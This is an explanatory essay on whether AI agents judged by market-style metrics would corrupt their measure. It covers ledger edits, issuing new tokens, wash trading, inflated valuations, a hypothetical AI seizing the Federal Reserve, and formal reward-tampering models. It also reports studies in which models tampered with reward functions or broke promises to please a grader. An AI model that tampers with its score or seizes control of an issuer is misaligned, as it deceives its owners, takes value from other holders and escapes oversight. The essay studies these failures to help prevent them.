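# Whether AI agents given a market-style goal would manipulate the measure

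## How an agent can change the number it is judged by

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as sending messages, running code or placing orders, and chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. A number is a convenient goal to give it. Suppose a company lets an agent use a bank account holding $10,000 and tells it to make the balance as large as possible by the end of the year. The company expects the agent to buy goods cheaply, sell them for more and keep costs down.

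An agent judged by the balance of a bank account could raise it by getting into the bank's database and typing in a larger figure. If the account held a digital token instead of dollars, and the agent could create tokens, it could raise the balance by creating a few million more. Whether an agent with such a goal would do these things depends on which systems it can access, how the goal is worded, and how training has shaped the agent.

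### The goal, the proxy and the counter

The *intended goal* is what the owner wants, which here is a business that makes money. The balance is a *proxy*, a quantity used in place of the intended goal because it is easier to measure. Profit, revenue, wealth, trading volume and a country's total output are proxies too. All of these are *market-style metrics*, numbers calculated from prices, payments or balances.

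Every such metric needs a *counter*, meaning the record or program that holds or computes the number. It may be a ledger, a field in a database or a script that adds up sales. The counter is easy to forget when the goal is a formula on paper. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a program receives a numerical reward for its behaviour and adjusts to get more. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) notes that even a reward as abstract as the score in a board game must be computed somewhere, and that an agent with enough freedom to act could tamper with the sensor that counts it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists the parts open to interference, from the human feedback that shapes the reward down to the machine register that holds it. A bank balance depends on a similar chain of payment messages,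 the bank's software, the database entry and the statement the owner reads.

When an agent is judged by a market-style metric such as sales, it can also help produce the data behind its own score, because the sales being counted may be ones it made. This is *self-referential measurement*. Amodei and colleagues describe a mild case, in which an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type. Larger type attracts more clicks, which count as popularity, so an ad that was briefly popular by chance can end up permanently on top. The system doesn't hack anything, but its choice of type size affects the click counts, so they no longer show which ads are useful.

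### Goodhart's law

The general principle comes from monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart advised the Bank of England on policy from 1968 to 1985 (Goodhart 1997, *Whither Now?*). In *Problems of Monetary Management*, which first appeared in 1975, Goodhart (1984) described the experience of running the British authorities' new 1971 approach to monetary management as "troublesome and at times unhappy". He concluded that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version most people now quote is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces through Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

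How badly a measure fails depends on the size of its worst errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a very basic model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. Goodhart's law is very weak if ξ follows a normal distribution, because huge discrepancies almost never occur. If ξ instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the law is strong, meaning that among the top values of M, a higher M goes with a lower G.

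Ordinary bookkeeping slips resemble the first case. A successful edit to the ledger resembles the second, because a good year's trading might add $20,000 to the account, while an edit can add any amount the field can hold. An agent that searches enough plans for the one with the highest balance will therefore find many corrupt plans at the top of its ranking, unless something removes them or lowers their scores. The model also understates the risk because it treats ξ as chance, when an agent can seek it out deliberately.

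Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, separate the deliberate version from three milder ones:

- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the winners on the proxy disappoint. Picking basketball players by height alone does this.
- In causal Goodhart, raising the proxy does nothing for the goal because the one never caused the other. Carrying an umbrella does not bring rain.
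- In extremal Goodhart, strong optimisation reaches conditions where the old correlation no longer exists.
- In adversarial Goodhart, an intelligent agent manipulates the proxy.

Adversarial Goodhart tends to appear only at the highest levels of optimisation power, so its absence in weak systems is weak evidence that stronger ones will avoid it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) left it out of their results because their models were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies, and warned that their findings might not hold for models that were. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) starts from agents that find and exploit weaknesses in the system that scores them.

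Choosing a better proxy is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all possible policies (rules for choosing actions), no proxy is unhackable except in trivial cases. They conclude that prevention in practice means restricting which policies the agent can adopt or how hard it optimises.

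### Four ways to corrupt a market-style metric

*Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that computes the score. *Metric gaming* means leaving that process intact and raising the score through a gap in its definition. Suppose the agent with the bank account borrows $50,000 on 31 December, bringing the balance to $60,000. This is gaming, because the bank has recorded the balance correctly but the owner's instruction didn't account for debts. According to Leike and colleagues, a better definition of the reward can in principle prevent gaming, whereas preventing tampering requires sounder software and hardware around the scoring process.

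Papers differ somewhat in how they use "gaming" and "tampering". Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) treats tampering as an extreme form of gaming. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two, but counts feeding false inputs to an intact scoring program as tampering. It is easier to classify cases by what the agent physically does.

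The crudest method is to alter the record. An agent could change its balance from 10,000 to 10,000,000 by adding three zeros, without anyone having paid it anything. Anthropic compares this to an employee who hacks into the payroll system and adds a zero to a monthly salary. Any market-style metric is open to this method because each has a counter. The defence is ordinary computer security, which can work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long engineering tasks, 38 of 2,912 trials contained some attempt to get the score without doing the work. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the verifier used its own clean copy of the source code and the checks.

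Locking the counter does not prevent issuance, the creation of new units of the currency, token or claim in which the metric is counted. The US Federal Reserve, for example, can issue dollars. Suppose one million tokens exist, and the agent holds 10,000 of them and controls the program that creates more. It creates nine million for itself and now holds 9,010,000 out of ten million. The ledger is still accurate, but the agent's score has risen 901-fold, while its share of all tokens has risen from 1% to about 90%. If all the tokens together still buy what they bought before, the agent's purchasing power has grown only about 90-fold, so the score exaggerates its gain. The gain in purchasing power is real, however, and it came entirely from the other holders, whose share fell from 99% to just under 10%.

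If the metric is revenue or trading volume, the agent can stage transactions. For example, it could open two accounts and sell a $100 gift card back and forth between them 1,000 times. This would record $100,000 in sales, but the card and the cash would end up where they started, apart from fees. Traders call this *wash trading*, which means dealing with oneself or an accomplice so that the records show activity although nothing of substance changes hands. The trick wouldn't raise the agent's score if its owner measured total cash instead of sales, because it doesn't increase the combined balance of the two accounts.

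Portfolios have a different weak point, the price the owner uses to value the holdings. Suppose the agent owns 100,000 shares of a rarely traded stock, last priced at $1.00. It buys 500 more for at most $750, bidding the price up to $1.50. Its 100,500 shares are now worth $150,750 on paper. The trades and the price were real and the arithmetic is correct, but the valuation rests on the false assumption that the agent could sell its 100,000 shares at close to $1.50.

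### Deceiving a customer is a different problem

An agent can also raise its balance by cheating the people it deals with. For example, it could describe a refurbished laptop worth $200 as new and sell it to a customer for $900. This is harmful and probably illegal, but the owner gets the large balance they asked for, and the measurement stays accurate because the $900 arrived and can be spent.

The difference matters because the remedies barely overlap. The laptop fraud would be just as profitable with a perfectly secure ledger, a currency nobody can inflate and an accurate price feed. Preventing it takes rules about conduct and someone to enforce them. The difference also matters for evidence, because an agent that lies to customers reveals something about its honesty but very little about whether it would edit its own books. A useful test is who ends up with a false belief. An agent that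 deceives a customer has taken value from a counterparty, but one that talks a bank clerk into crediting money that never came in has altered the record, so that case belongs with the typed-in zeros.

### Wanting the number, or wanting what it stands for

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "X-seeker" for a pattern in an AI system that favours actions it believes will lead to X. The term describes and predicts behaviour without making any claim about the system's internal structure. In this sense, we can ask whether an agent seeks the number it is judged by or what that number is meant to measure.

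Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a button whenever their agent does something they like. A capable enough agent would do better by taking control of the button than by working out what the programmers want. Guarding the button would only put the programmers in a contest with the agent. Demski and Garrabrant then change the design so that the agent scores the predicted outcome of each plan with its current scoring rule and picks the plan with the highest score. A plan to seize the button gains nothing under that rule, because the rule scores what happens in the world rather than button presses. They credit the idea to Daniel Dewey, who published it in 2011.

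In the bank account example, an agent that seeks a high reading counts the typed-in zeros as success, but an agent that seeks money for the business does not, because it still has the same $10,000 and now a false statement. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all rational goal-seeking systems will act like the second agent and protect their measurement of utility from corruption. Tomasik (2014) was more guarded. He suggested that agents may avoid faking their reward signals either because they are too limited to know how or because they are capable enough to see that faking would defeat their current goals, but he called the argument speculative and thought experience with real systems might refute it.

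*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2026) provides some of that experience. The researchers trained one of Anthropic's larger models on 80 environments that they knew to be exploitable. The model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. Where no clear grader was present, it appeared aligned. The researchers left the loopholes in on purpose, but they consider the set-up a plausible proxy for a real training run in which developers make no serious effort to close them. Omohundro's exceptions may not be so rare among systems that learn from reward.

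The reassuring argument also has a gap that matters most for market-style goals. An agent that judges plans by its present criterion is only as safe as that criterion. If the criterion is "tokens credited to this account", nine million newly created tokens satisfy it in full, and the agent has deceived no one, including itself. Pursuing the measured quantity instead of its reading rules out editing the ledger, but it rules out issuance, wash trades and inflated prices only if the goal refers to something beyond tokens, sales and quoted prices. Demski and Garrabrant say plainly that specifying the goal remains unsolved.

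### A learned tendency, or a plan made from the goal

An agent may edit a ledger out of a habit it learned in training, or because it has a stated goal and works out that editing the ledger would help achieve it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of pure habit, in which a model that has learned to mark difficult software tests as "skip" can do so every time without reasoning about how it is scored. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also distinguishes such rote patterns from motivations aimed at reward.

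*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model acts from a fixed habit or in response to what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the company's leadership demands honesty; in the other, these preferences are swapped. They then gave both copies a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A fixed habit of promise-breaking would have produced similar rates in both copies. The model's sensitivity to the grader grew over the course of training, so this sensitivity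 can itself become a habit, a general tendency to plan around whoever does the grading.

An agent can also form a plan to change the number just by working on its assigned task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the instructions mention neither evaluation nor oversight, and an agent finds an exploitable parser or scoring script during ordinary exploration of its workspace. The agent with the bank account could likewise find a writable ledger without looking for one.

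*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. An agent is usually told to increase its owner's bank balance only after training, so the balance was not part of the reward that shaped it. A habit of skipping software tests may have no equivalent in running a shop or trading on an exchange, and developers who find the habit can try to train it out. But an agent that works out from its instructions the easiest way to raise a number could manipulate a ledger without having practised on one, so the owner has to consider which figures the agent can change and exactly what it has been told to increase.

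## The 2008 argument about an AI that maximises dollars

An early argument about issuance took place in the comments on *Magical Categories*, an August 2008 blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He was criticising Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then reward them for producing it. Yudkowsky objected that labelled examples never settle which new cases belong to a category. A machine trained on photographs of smiles might count a molecule-sized model of a smiling face as a smile, and a powerful machine could make such models in vast numbers. The flaw would stay hidden at first, because a weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people.

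A commenter whom another participant called Tim proposed maximising dollars as a more practical goal. Tim argued that companies would build early AIs to increase their own value, and wrote, "A utility function measured in dollars seems fairly unambiguous." A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Tim also thought AI might well grow out of the stock market, as trading programs gradually took over investment decisions. Tim found it much easier to see who would pay for that than who would pay for a machine that maximised happiness.

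One commenter objected that dollars are tokens in a vast and partly consensual game, so teaching a machine what they mean would be about as hard as teaching it to judge happiness. Another replied with only "Oy vey" and a link to an encyclopedia article on hyperinflation. This did not persuade Tim, so a critic explained the point explicitly.

### Taking over the Federal Reserve

The critic wrote that an AI that wanted as many US dollars as possible could do astronomically better by seizing the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, than by any commercial activity. It could then have the Fed issue banknotes with a face value of $3^^^3. In this notation for very large numbers, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes.

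The critic assumed that the utility function defines a dollar as something the Federal Reserve issues. A designer might add this clause to exclude forged notes, and that would work, but it would also give the AI a reason to capture the Fed. The AI would then need to preserve only as much of the institution as the definition required. For example, it could abolish monetary policy and keep a printing press with the required legal status.

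According to Econbrowser's *Federal Reserve balance sheet*, the Fed historically created deposits mainly by buying US government debt, and the deposits ended up as cash held by the public. That cash is a liability of the Fed, and in December 2007 it made up 89% of the Fed's liabilities. The critic's plan would therefore fail if the AI's score were the net worth of everything it controlled, including the Fed, because each new note would count as both an asset and a debt, and the two would cancel. The AI would have to keep the Fed outside its own accounts and receive the notes as a private holder. A designer could try to forbid this by counting every entity the AI controls, but would then need a definition of control that the AI couldn't get around.

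### How much richer printing makes the agent

"Astronomically better" describes the number of dollars. The gain in purchasing power is smaller, though still very large, as in the earlier token example. Suppose the agent holds 10 of an economy's 1,000 units of money and prints 990 more. Its nominal wealth rises 100-fold, to 1,000 units, but the economy now has 1,990 units and the same quantity of goods. If prices rise in proportion to the money supply, by 99%, the agent's 1,000 units buy what 502.5 units bought before. Its share of all purchasing power has risen from 1% to just over 50%.

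The standard way to correct for rising prices is to divide a money amount by a price index, called a *deflator*. In a simple version, statisticians price a fixed basket of goods at two dates and divide the later cost by the earlier one. In the example, the basket's cost rises from 100 units to 199, so the index is 1.99. Dividing the agent's 1,000 units by 1.99 gives 502.5. This reduces the agent's gain from 100-fold to 50-fold, which matches the increase in what it can buy.

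An agent that holds *h* units of money out of *M* and prints *x* more multiplies its nominal wealth by (*h* + *x*)/*h*, which has no upper limit. Its deflated wealth is multiplied by that factor times *M*/(*M* + *x*), and the product never exceeds *M*/*h*. An agent that starts with 1% of the money can become at most 100 times richer in deflated terms, because it can't own more than all the money.

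| Units printed | Agent's holding | Nominal gain | Price index | Agent's share | Deflated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1× | 1.00 | 1% | 1× |
| 990 | 1,000 | 100× | 1.99 | 50.3% | 50.3× |
| 9,990 | 10,000 | 1,000× | 10.99 | 91.0% | 91.0× |
| 99,990 | 100,000 | 10,000× | 100.99 | 99.0% | 99.0× |

A deflator removes nearly all the incentive to go from 99,990 new units to 3^^^3, but little of the incentive to add the first 990, which give the AI half of all it could take.

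The table assumes that people go on using the currency. Suppose that after the agent prints 99,990 units, most sellers switch to foreign money, and the whole currency supply buys only a tenth of what it did before. The agent then owns 99% of a tenth, or less than 10% of the original purchasing power. It would have done better to print 990 units and keep public confidence. So an agent with a deflated goal has a reason to print in moderation, but one that counts nominal units does not. Prices also take a while to rise, so an agent that spends its new units before then gets more for them than the table shows.

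The deflator gives the agent a second number to manipulate. Halving the index doubles the deflated score, as doubling the money would. In the example, the agent could sell the goods in the basket at their old prices whenever statisticians collected prices. The index would stay at 1.00 and the agent would score 1,000 instead of 502.5, less the cost of holding those prices down. The agent could also exploit the choice of goods in the basket. The critic observed that nobody can make new original Van Goghs, and that a basket containing a good no longer on offer might break the function that relies on it. Statisticians replace missing goods with substitutes, so an agent could buy up an item whose price had risen sharply, and the statisticians might replace it with a cheaper one.

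### Gold, oil and the oil bank

Tim soon switched from dollars to wealth. Tim argued that wealth measures access to resources, so anyone who distrusts a currency can convert it to gold, silver or barrels of oil, and that wealth, unlike happiness, is easy to measure and hard to counterfeit.

Measuring the AI's goal in gold instead of dollars would be a real improvement. Four days after Yudkowsky's post, Unenumerated's *Antiques, time, gold, and bit gold* (2008) described money as something that societies make "unforgeably costly", whether through collectibles, commodity standards or, for modern currencies, accounting. An AI that controls the Federal Reserve controls that accounting and can create dollars with almost no effort. If its goal instead counts grams of gold in a vault, it has to mine, buy or steal the gold.

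Most people who own gold or oil as an investment, however, hold a claim on it, and an agent can issue claims. The critic imagined an AI that sets up an oil bank and issues vouchers, each good for one barrel, for far more oil than the bank holds. Tim replied that the market would not redeem the vouchers, so they would be worthless, and everyone, including the AI, would realise this. The critic answered that the bank would exchange any particular voucher for a barrel on request. A utility function that refers to the values of particular items could therefore assign every voucher the full market price.

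Suppose, using invented figures, that the bank has 1,000 barrels of oil and oil sells for $80 a barrel. It issues a million vouchers and the AI keeps them all. An inspector who picks a voucher at random and presents it gets a barrel of oil. Valued one at a time, the vouchers are worth $80 million, but the bank has only $80,000 worth of oil. Tim is right that an informed buyer wouldn't pay $80 for a voucher when there are a thousand of them for every barrel. But the AI doesn't need a buyer. It owns both the bank and the vouchers, so it can avoid a run on the bank by not redeeming them. Any single voucher can be exchanged for oil, but all of them together cannot, so the AI's score depends on whether its goal values the vouchers individually or together.

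Honest accounting has the same gap. People often value the gold in Fort Knox, the US government's depository, by multiplying its weight by the market price. The critic pointed out that nobody could sell it all without crashing the price. A designer could instead value a holding at what all of it would sell for, but would then have to specify how long the sale may take, who the buyers are and what they know. A sale spread over 20 years would bring in more than one completed by Friday. The critic concluded that any precise definition of wealth that captures what people want would involve a huge number of such value-laden decisions.

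### The wirehead reply

Tim's main counterargument was that the oil bank is an example of "the wirehead fallacy framed in economic terms". Wireheading takes its name from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever for stimulation and lost interest in food. Tim thought it was a fallacy to assume that a capable AI would do something similar with its own reward, and cited Omohundro's view that AIs will try to prevent "counterfeit utility", meaning a high score without the thing the score stands for.

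Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, explained the idea with a chess-playing robot. The robot has an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its utility function is to make the register as large as possible, it can stop playing chess and just increment the register. A utility function that refers to what the designer wants to happen in the world avoids this problem. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, quotes a fuller version from Omohundro's 2008 paper. In that version, the machine imagines a variant of itself that increments the register, predicts that this variant would win no more games, and so works hard to avoid becoming it.

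The critic replied that the oil bank isn't wireheading at all, because the AI doesn't adjust any reward counter. It fully satisfies a utility function that fails to pick out what the designers wanted. An AI will indeed guard against counterfeit utility, but it uses its current utility function to decide what is counterfeit. "If the utility function isn't what you wanted, this doesn't help." (An agent that judges its plans this way is doing current-reward optimisation.)

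The critic was right on this point, as Omohundro's own example shows. Suppose the chess robot's utility function counts games won under the rules of chess. The robot could build a second program that resigns on its first move, then beat it a billion times a day. Every win would be real and the register would be accurate. The dollar maximiser is in the same position. It would reject forged notes, and might spend heavily on catching forgers, because forgeries don't count towards its goal. But it could still increase its total by capturing the Federal Reserve and having it issue notes, since those would be genuine.

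Calling the AI's new dollars "counterfeit" utility switches from the AI's own standard, by which they are genuine, to society's. Following Omohundro, Yampolskiy lists currency counterfeiting as a human form of wireheading, since money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services and a counterfeiter gets it without producing any. That makes sense if the utility is society's. Yampolskiy treats the failure the critic described as a separate problem, "perverse instantiation", in which a machine carries out the wording of an order in a way its owner would hate.

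### Wanting real resources instead

Tim repeated that the goal was to maximise actual access to real-world resources, not the value of some internal register. He said the measure didn't need to be very precise. The number of grams of gold the agent could buy would work pretty well, and a more careful designer could use a portfolio of chemical elements, space and energy, in proportion to expected needs. Tim said you would hardly mind ending up with slightly too much gold, "provided you were still a billionaire".

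Defining the goal this way solves the problem with the oil bank, because vouchers without oil behind them give no access to oil, but it doesn't solve the problem with the Federal Reserve. An agent that cares only about real resources can still gain by printing 990 units and spending them. If the price of gold doubles along with everything else, its 1,000 units buy about 50 times as many grams as its original 10 did. The agent would now print money as a means of getting resources, and would probably print less of it, but the other holders would still lose half of what they had.

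Whether rough measurement is good enough depends on the scoring formula. If the score is a weighted sum and the designer sets the weight on gold slightly too high, a powerful agent may find that gold earns the most points per unit of effort and produce nothing else. If the score depends on whichever resource is scarcest relative to its target, setting the gold target 1% too high produces roughly 1% too much gold. Tim's portfolio "in proportion to your expected needs" sounds more like the second formula, and the claim about the contented billionaire is reasonable for small errors in the targets.

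Neither formula gives any weight to things the designer left out. A later commenter predicted that an AI maximising resources would cut down all the trees for lumber and turn all the animals into oil, even if technology no longer needed either. The commenter added that if the designer somehow valued every resource correctly and told the AI to turn them into products people want, one of the products would be highly carcinogenic, because nobody had told the AI that people dislike that. The commenter concluded that only an AI that knew what people wanted could produce wealth in the sense they care about, and that such an AI wouldn't need a wealth target. The AI could cause these disasters without falsifying any measurement, since the lumber and oil would be real and correctly counted. A count of physical resources is less open to manipulation than a count of dollars, but it leaves the designer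 with the harder problem of listing everything that matters.

### What the argument assumes

The prediction about the Federal Reserve depends on three disputable assumptions: that the AI pursues its goal literally, that it is powerful enough to take over a central bank, and that its goal includes no penalty for doing so.

*AI prediction case study 5* tests Omohundro's general claims against human beings and finds a poor fit. People are not expected-utility maximisers. The closest are probably financial traders, who try to maximise expected money, but only at work. This shows that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a single-minded maximiser, but it is less reassuring about a machine deliberately built to maximise a balance.

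The AI researcher Shane Legg also challenged literalism in the original thread. Legg expected a superintelligent machine to form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, and suspected that designers could find those models inside it and make them its goals. Yudkowsky replied that a model built to predict what people approve of would include drugs, bribes and deception among the causes of approval. The same would apply to wealth, since a forged bank statement also makes people believe that someone is rich. But the two agreed that understanding a concept doesn't make a machine adopt it as a goal. An AI could know why people want dollars and still maximise the number of notes.

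The assumption that the AI is very powerful matters most when the issuer is as well defended as the Federal Reserve. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI with only a moderate chance of defeating humanity has less motive to fight and more to cooperate. The choice depends on whether cooperation or conflict has the higher expected utility. Suppose honest trade would reliably turn the agent's 10 units into 20, a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, and a successful one would let it print 990 units. With a deflated goal, success is worth 502.5, so a takeover attempt has higher expected utility than trade only if its chance of success is above about 4%. With a nominal goal and notes of $3^^^3, the attempt has higher expected utility at any probability a person could write out in decimals. Shulman's argument is therefore reassuring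 only if the gain from a takeover is limited, and setting that limit may be the most useful thing a deflator does.

Yudkowsky mentioned in the thread that another contributor to the blog expected advanced AI to be spread through a whole economy, while Yudkowsky himself expected its power to be concentrated in a single mind. If AI were spread through the economy, an agent trying to print dollars would face many other holders of money, some as capable as itself, with good reason to stop it. But an agent that already runs the program that issues a token doesn't need great power to issue more.

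*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, singles out the last assumption, that any means will do, in Omohundro's argument. Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for designers to penalise bad methods. The penalty would need careful design, because a fine in dollars can't deter an agent that can print more dollars to pay it. A flat ban on issuing money would avoid that problem, but it would have to cover whatever the agent got others to do. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro warned of a similar evasion, suggesting that an AI with a built-in revulsion against changing its own code might build other agents to do the work it couldn't do itself.

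## A formal model of reward tampering and the designs meant to prevent it

The commenters of 2008 disagreed about whether an AI would corrupt its own measure of success, and they had no agreed method for settling the question. Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind later supplied a method for part of it. They ask when a reinforcement learning agent has an *instrumental goal* to tamper with its reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise the reward it observes.

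A design that leaves the agent nothing to gain from tampering should keep working however capable the agent becomes, but a guard on the reward process may not.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

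An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. Suppose an agent runs a shop and its reward is revenue. Its prices affect sales, and sales affect revenue, so it may have a reason to influence sales. The weather also affects sales, but no arrow runs from the agent's decisions to the weather, so the agent can't have an instrumental goal to influence it. An arrow shows only that an influence is possible, so the diagram can rule out a motive but can't prove that one exists.

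If something affects the reward only through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to learn more from it. For example, the shop's agent might pay for a better sales forecast, but it would have no reason to inflate the forecast, since that would only lead it to order too much stock.

Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to study two main kinds of tampering. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that turns information about the world into a reward. This includes feedback tampering, in which the agent corrupts the human judgements or updates that train the program. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program intact but gives it false information. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to make it appear that the car has reached its destination, and stops driving.

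### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The owner wants diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. At each time step the agent receives

reward = *a* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *b* × (rocks in the goal area),

where *a* and *b* are each either +1 or −1. The owner intends *a* = +1 and *b* = −1, but the program starts with the signs the wrong way round, so it rewards rocks.

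The agent can change these numbers in two ways. If it walks over the tile just below its starting place, where the user stands, the user corrects both signs. Two other tiles hold *a* and *b* themselves, and stepping on one flips that number's sign.

An agent that maximises the reward it observes will set both numbers to +1 and then collect rocks as well as diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, the owner's intended reward would be 1 − 1 = 0, but the agent receives 2. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's first action, through the reward function, to its later rewards.

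### The same choices on a ledger

Suppose an agent runs a shop for three days. Each day of trading brings in $100 from customers. The shop also borrows $1,000 every day to pay suppliers. Each evening a program reads the ledger and applies a rule that all money received except loans counts as income.

On the first of three days, the agent can trade, edit the balance by entering a false receipt for $5,000, or rewrite the rule so that loans count as income from the second day on. It trades on the other two days in every case.

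Write *S*ₜ for the state of the world at time *t*, Θₜ for the reward function in force at that time, and *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ) for the resulting reward. A standard agent at time *k* maximises

Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ), summed from *t* = *k* + 1 to the end.

It scores each future day by whatever rule will be in force on that day. Current-reward optimisation changes one subscript:

Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ), summed over the same days.

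The agent now scores every future day by the rule in force at the moment it decides. On the ledger, the two objectives give these totals:

| First day's action | Standard objective | Current-reward objective |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | $300 | $300 |
| Enter a false receipt | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Rewrite the rule | $2,200 | $200 |

Under the standard objective, rewriting the rule is worth $1,100 on each of the last two days, far more than honest trade. Under the current-reward objective, rewriting the rule wastes a day because the present rule gives nothing for loans. The agent can still change the rule but no longer has a motive to. The false receipt remains the best plan, however, because the present rule relies on the ledger, which is wrong.

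Everitt and colleagues trace this design to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem.

The result assumes that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If lenders could read the shop's rule and offered better terms to agents with certain rules, the agent would have a reason to adopt one of those rules. The result also assumes that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on which rule is in force later.

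### When the owner changes the rule

An agent that always uses its current rule can undo its own work. In the grid, it might push rocks into the goal area, have its signs corrected, and then push them back out. Designers can deal with this in two ways, with very different results.

One kind of agent takes future changes to its goal into account when it plans. If the reward function also carries no information about how the world will develop, the only reason this agent could have to influence that function is to preserve it. In the grid, the agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Omohundro had argued that AIs would protect their goals in this way. The drawback in this example is that the agent protects a faulty goal.

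The other kind of agent plans as if its present rule would govern all its future actions, so it has no reason to seek out or avoid the user. It sets off to collect rocks, walks over the user's tile on the way, has its signs corrected, and then collects diamonds as intended.

Suppose the shop's owner realises that the rule should subtract the cost of stock and sends an accountant to change it. The first agent has a reason to keep the accountant out, and the second doesn't. But the second agent also has no reason to guard the rule against a hacker or an accident, so the better choice depends on whether the owner is more worried about an agent that resists corrections or one that leaves the rule unprotected.

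### Protecting the feedback

The owner could instead teach the agent the rule by marking sample transactions as income or not income. The agent might then pester the owner into marking loans as income. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs in which the agent gains nothing by doing this.

A *direct learning* agent treats the marks as evidence of what the owner really means by income, and it maximises its best estimate of that. A mark obtained by pestering is poor evidence, so the agent gains little from pestering. It does have a motive to get more informative marks, which is usually welcome but could extend to interrogating the owner by force. The designer also has the difficult task of specifying in advance how the marks relate to the owner's real wishes, including when the agent has interfered. The agent can't learn this relation from experience because it never observes the wishes.

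A *counterfactual* agent uses the rule the owner would have taught if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as handing over the records and keeping quiet. The designer no longer has to specify how the marks relate to the owner's wishes, but the agent must predict what the owner would have done. The agent may also ignore a real correction if the owner wouldn't have made it in the imagined case. Both designs can require a lot of computation.

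Feedback can also be distorted when the agent has no incentive to tamper with it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. If the better answers also tend to promote a particular brand, the second model can learn to reward the promotion because raters prefer those answers. This can happen even if the model that writes the answers does not detect that it is in training. Removing the instrumental goal to tamper would not prevent it.

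### Protecting the inputs

The false receipt needs a different remedy, such as basing the reward on everything the agent has done and observed, so that the reward function can withhold reward after a false entry. A suitable function exists whenever a fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, because the function could reward only that sequence. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the grid in which the agent can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. The function would give reward only if the agent took one step up and one to the right, and then stopped. They admit that this is impractical, since a designer who knows the right moves could program them directly.

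The other remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to reward the agent according to its own beliefs about the world. The shop's agent typed in the receipt, so it knows that no customer paid $5,000. Its reward for that plan is therefore only the $200 from the last two days, which is less than it would get for trading honestly.

This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. An agent might store 90% confidence that a customer has paid as (0.9, 0.1) and, after an update, as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that wasn't changed to match would then reward the opposite behaviour. The agent's observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, whether it has done the task. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether designers can give an agent an incentive to keep its beliefs transparent.

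### Genuine new dollars

Suppose the shop's agent gains control of the issuer, as in the 2008 argument, and has 5,000 newly issued dollars paid into the shop's account on the first day. The rule counts all money received except loans, so the plan is worth $5,200 under both the standard objective and the current-reward objective. It is worth the same if the designer scores the agent on its beliefs, because the agent correctly believes that the money arrived.

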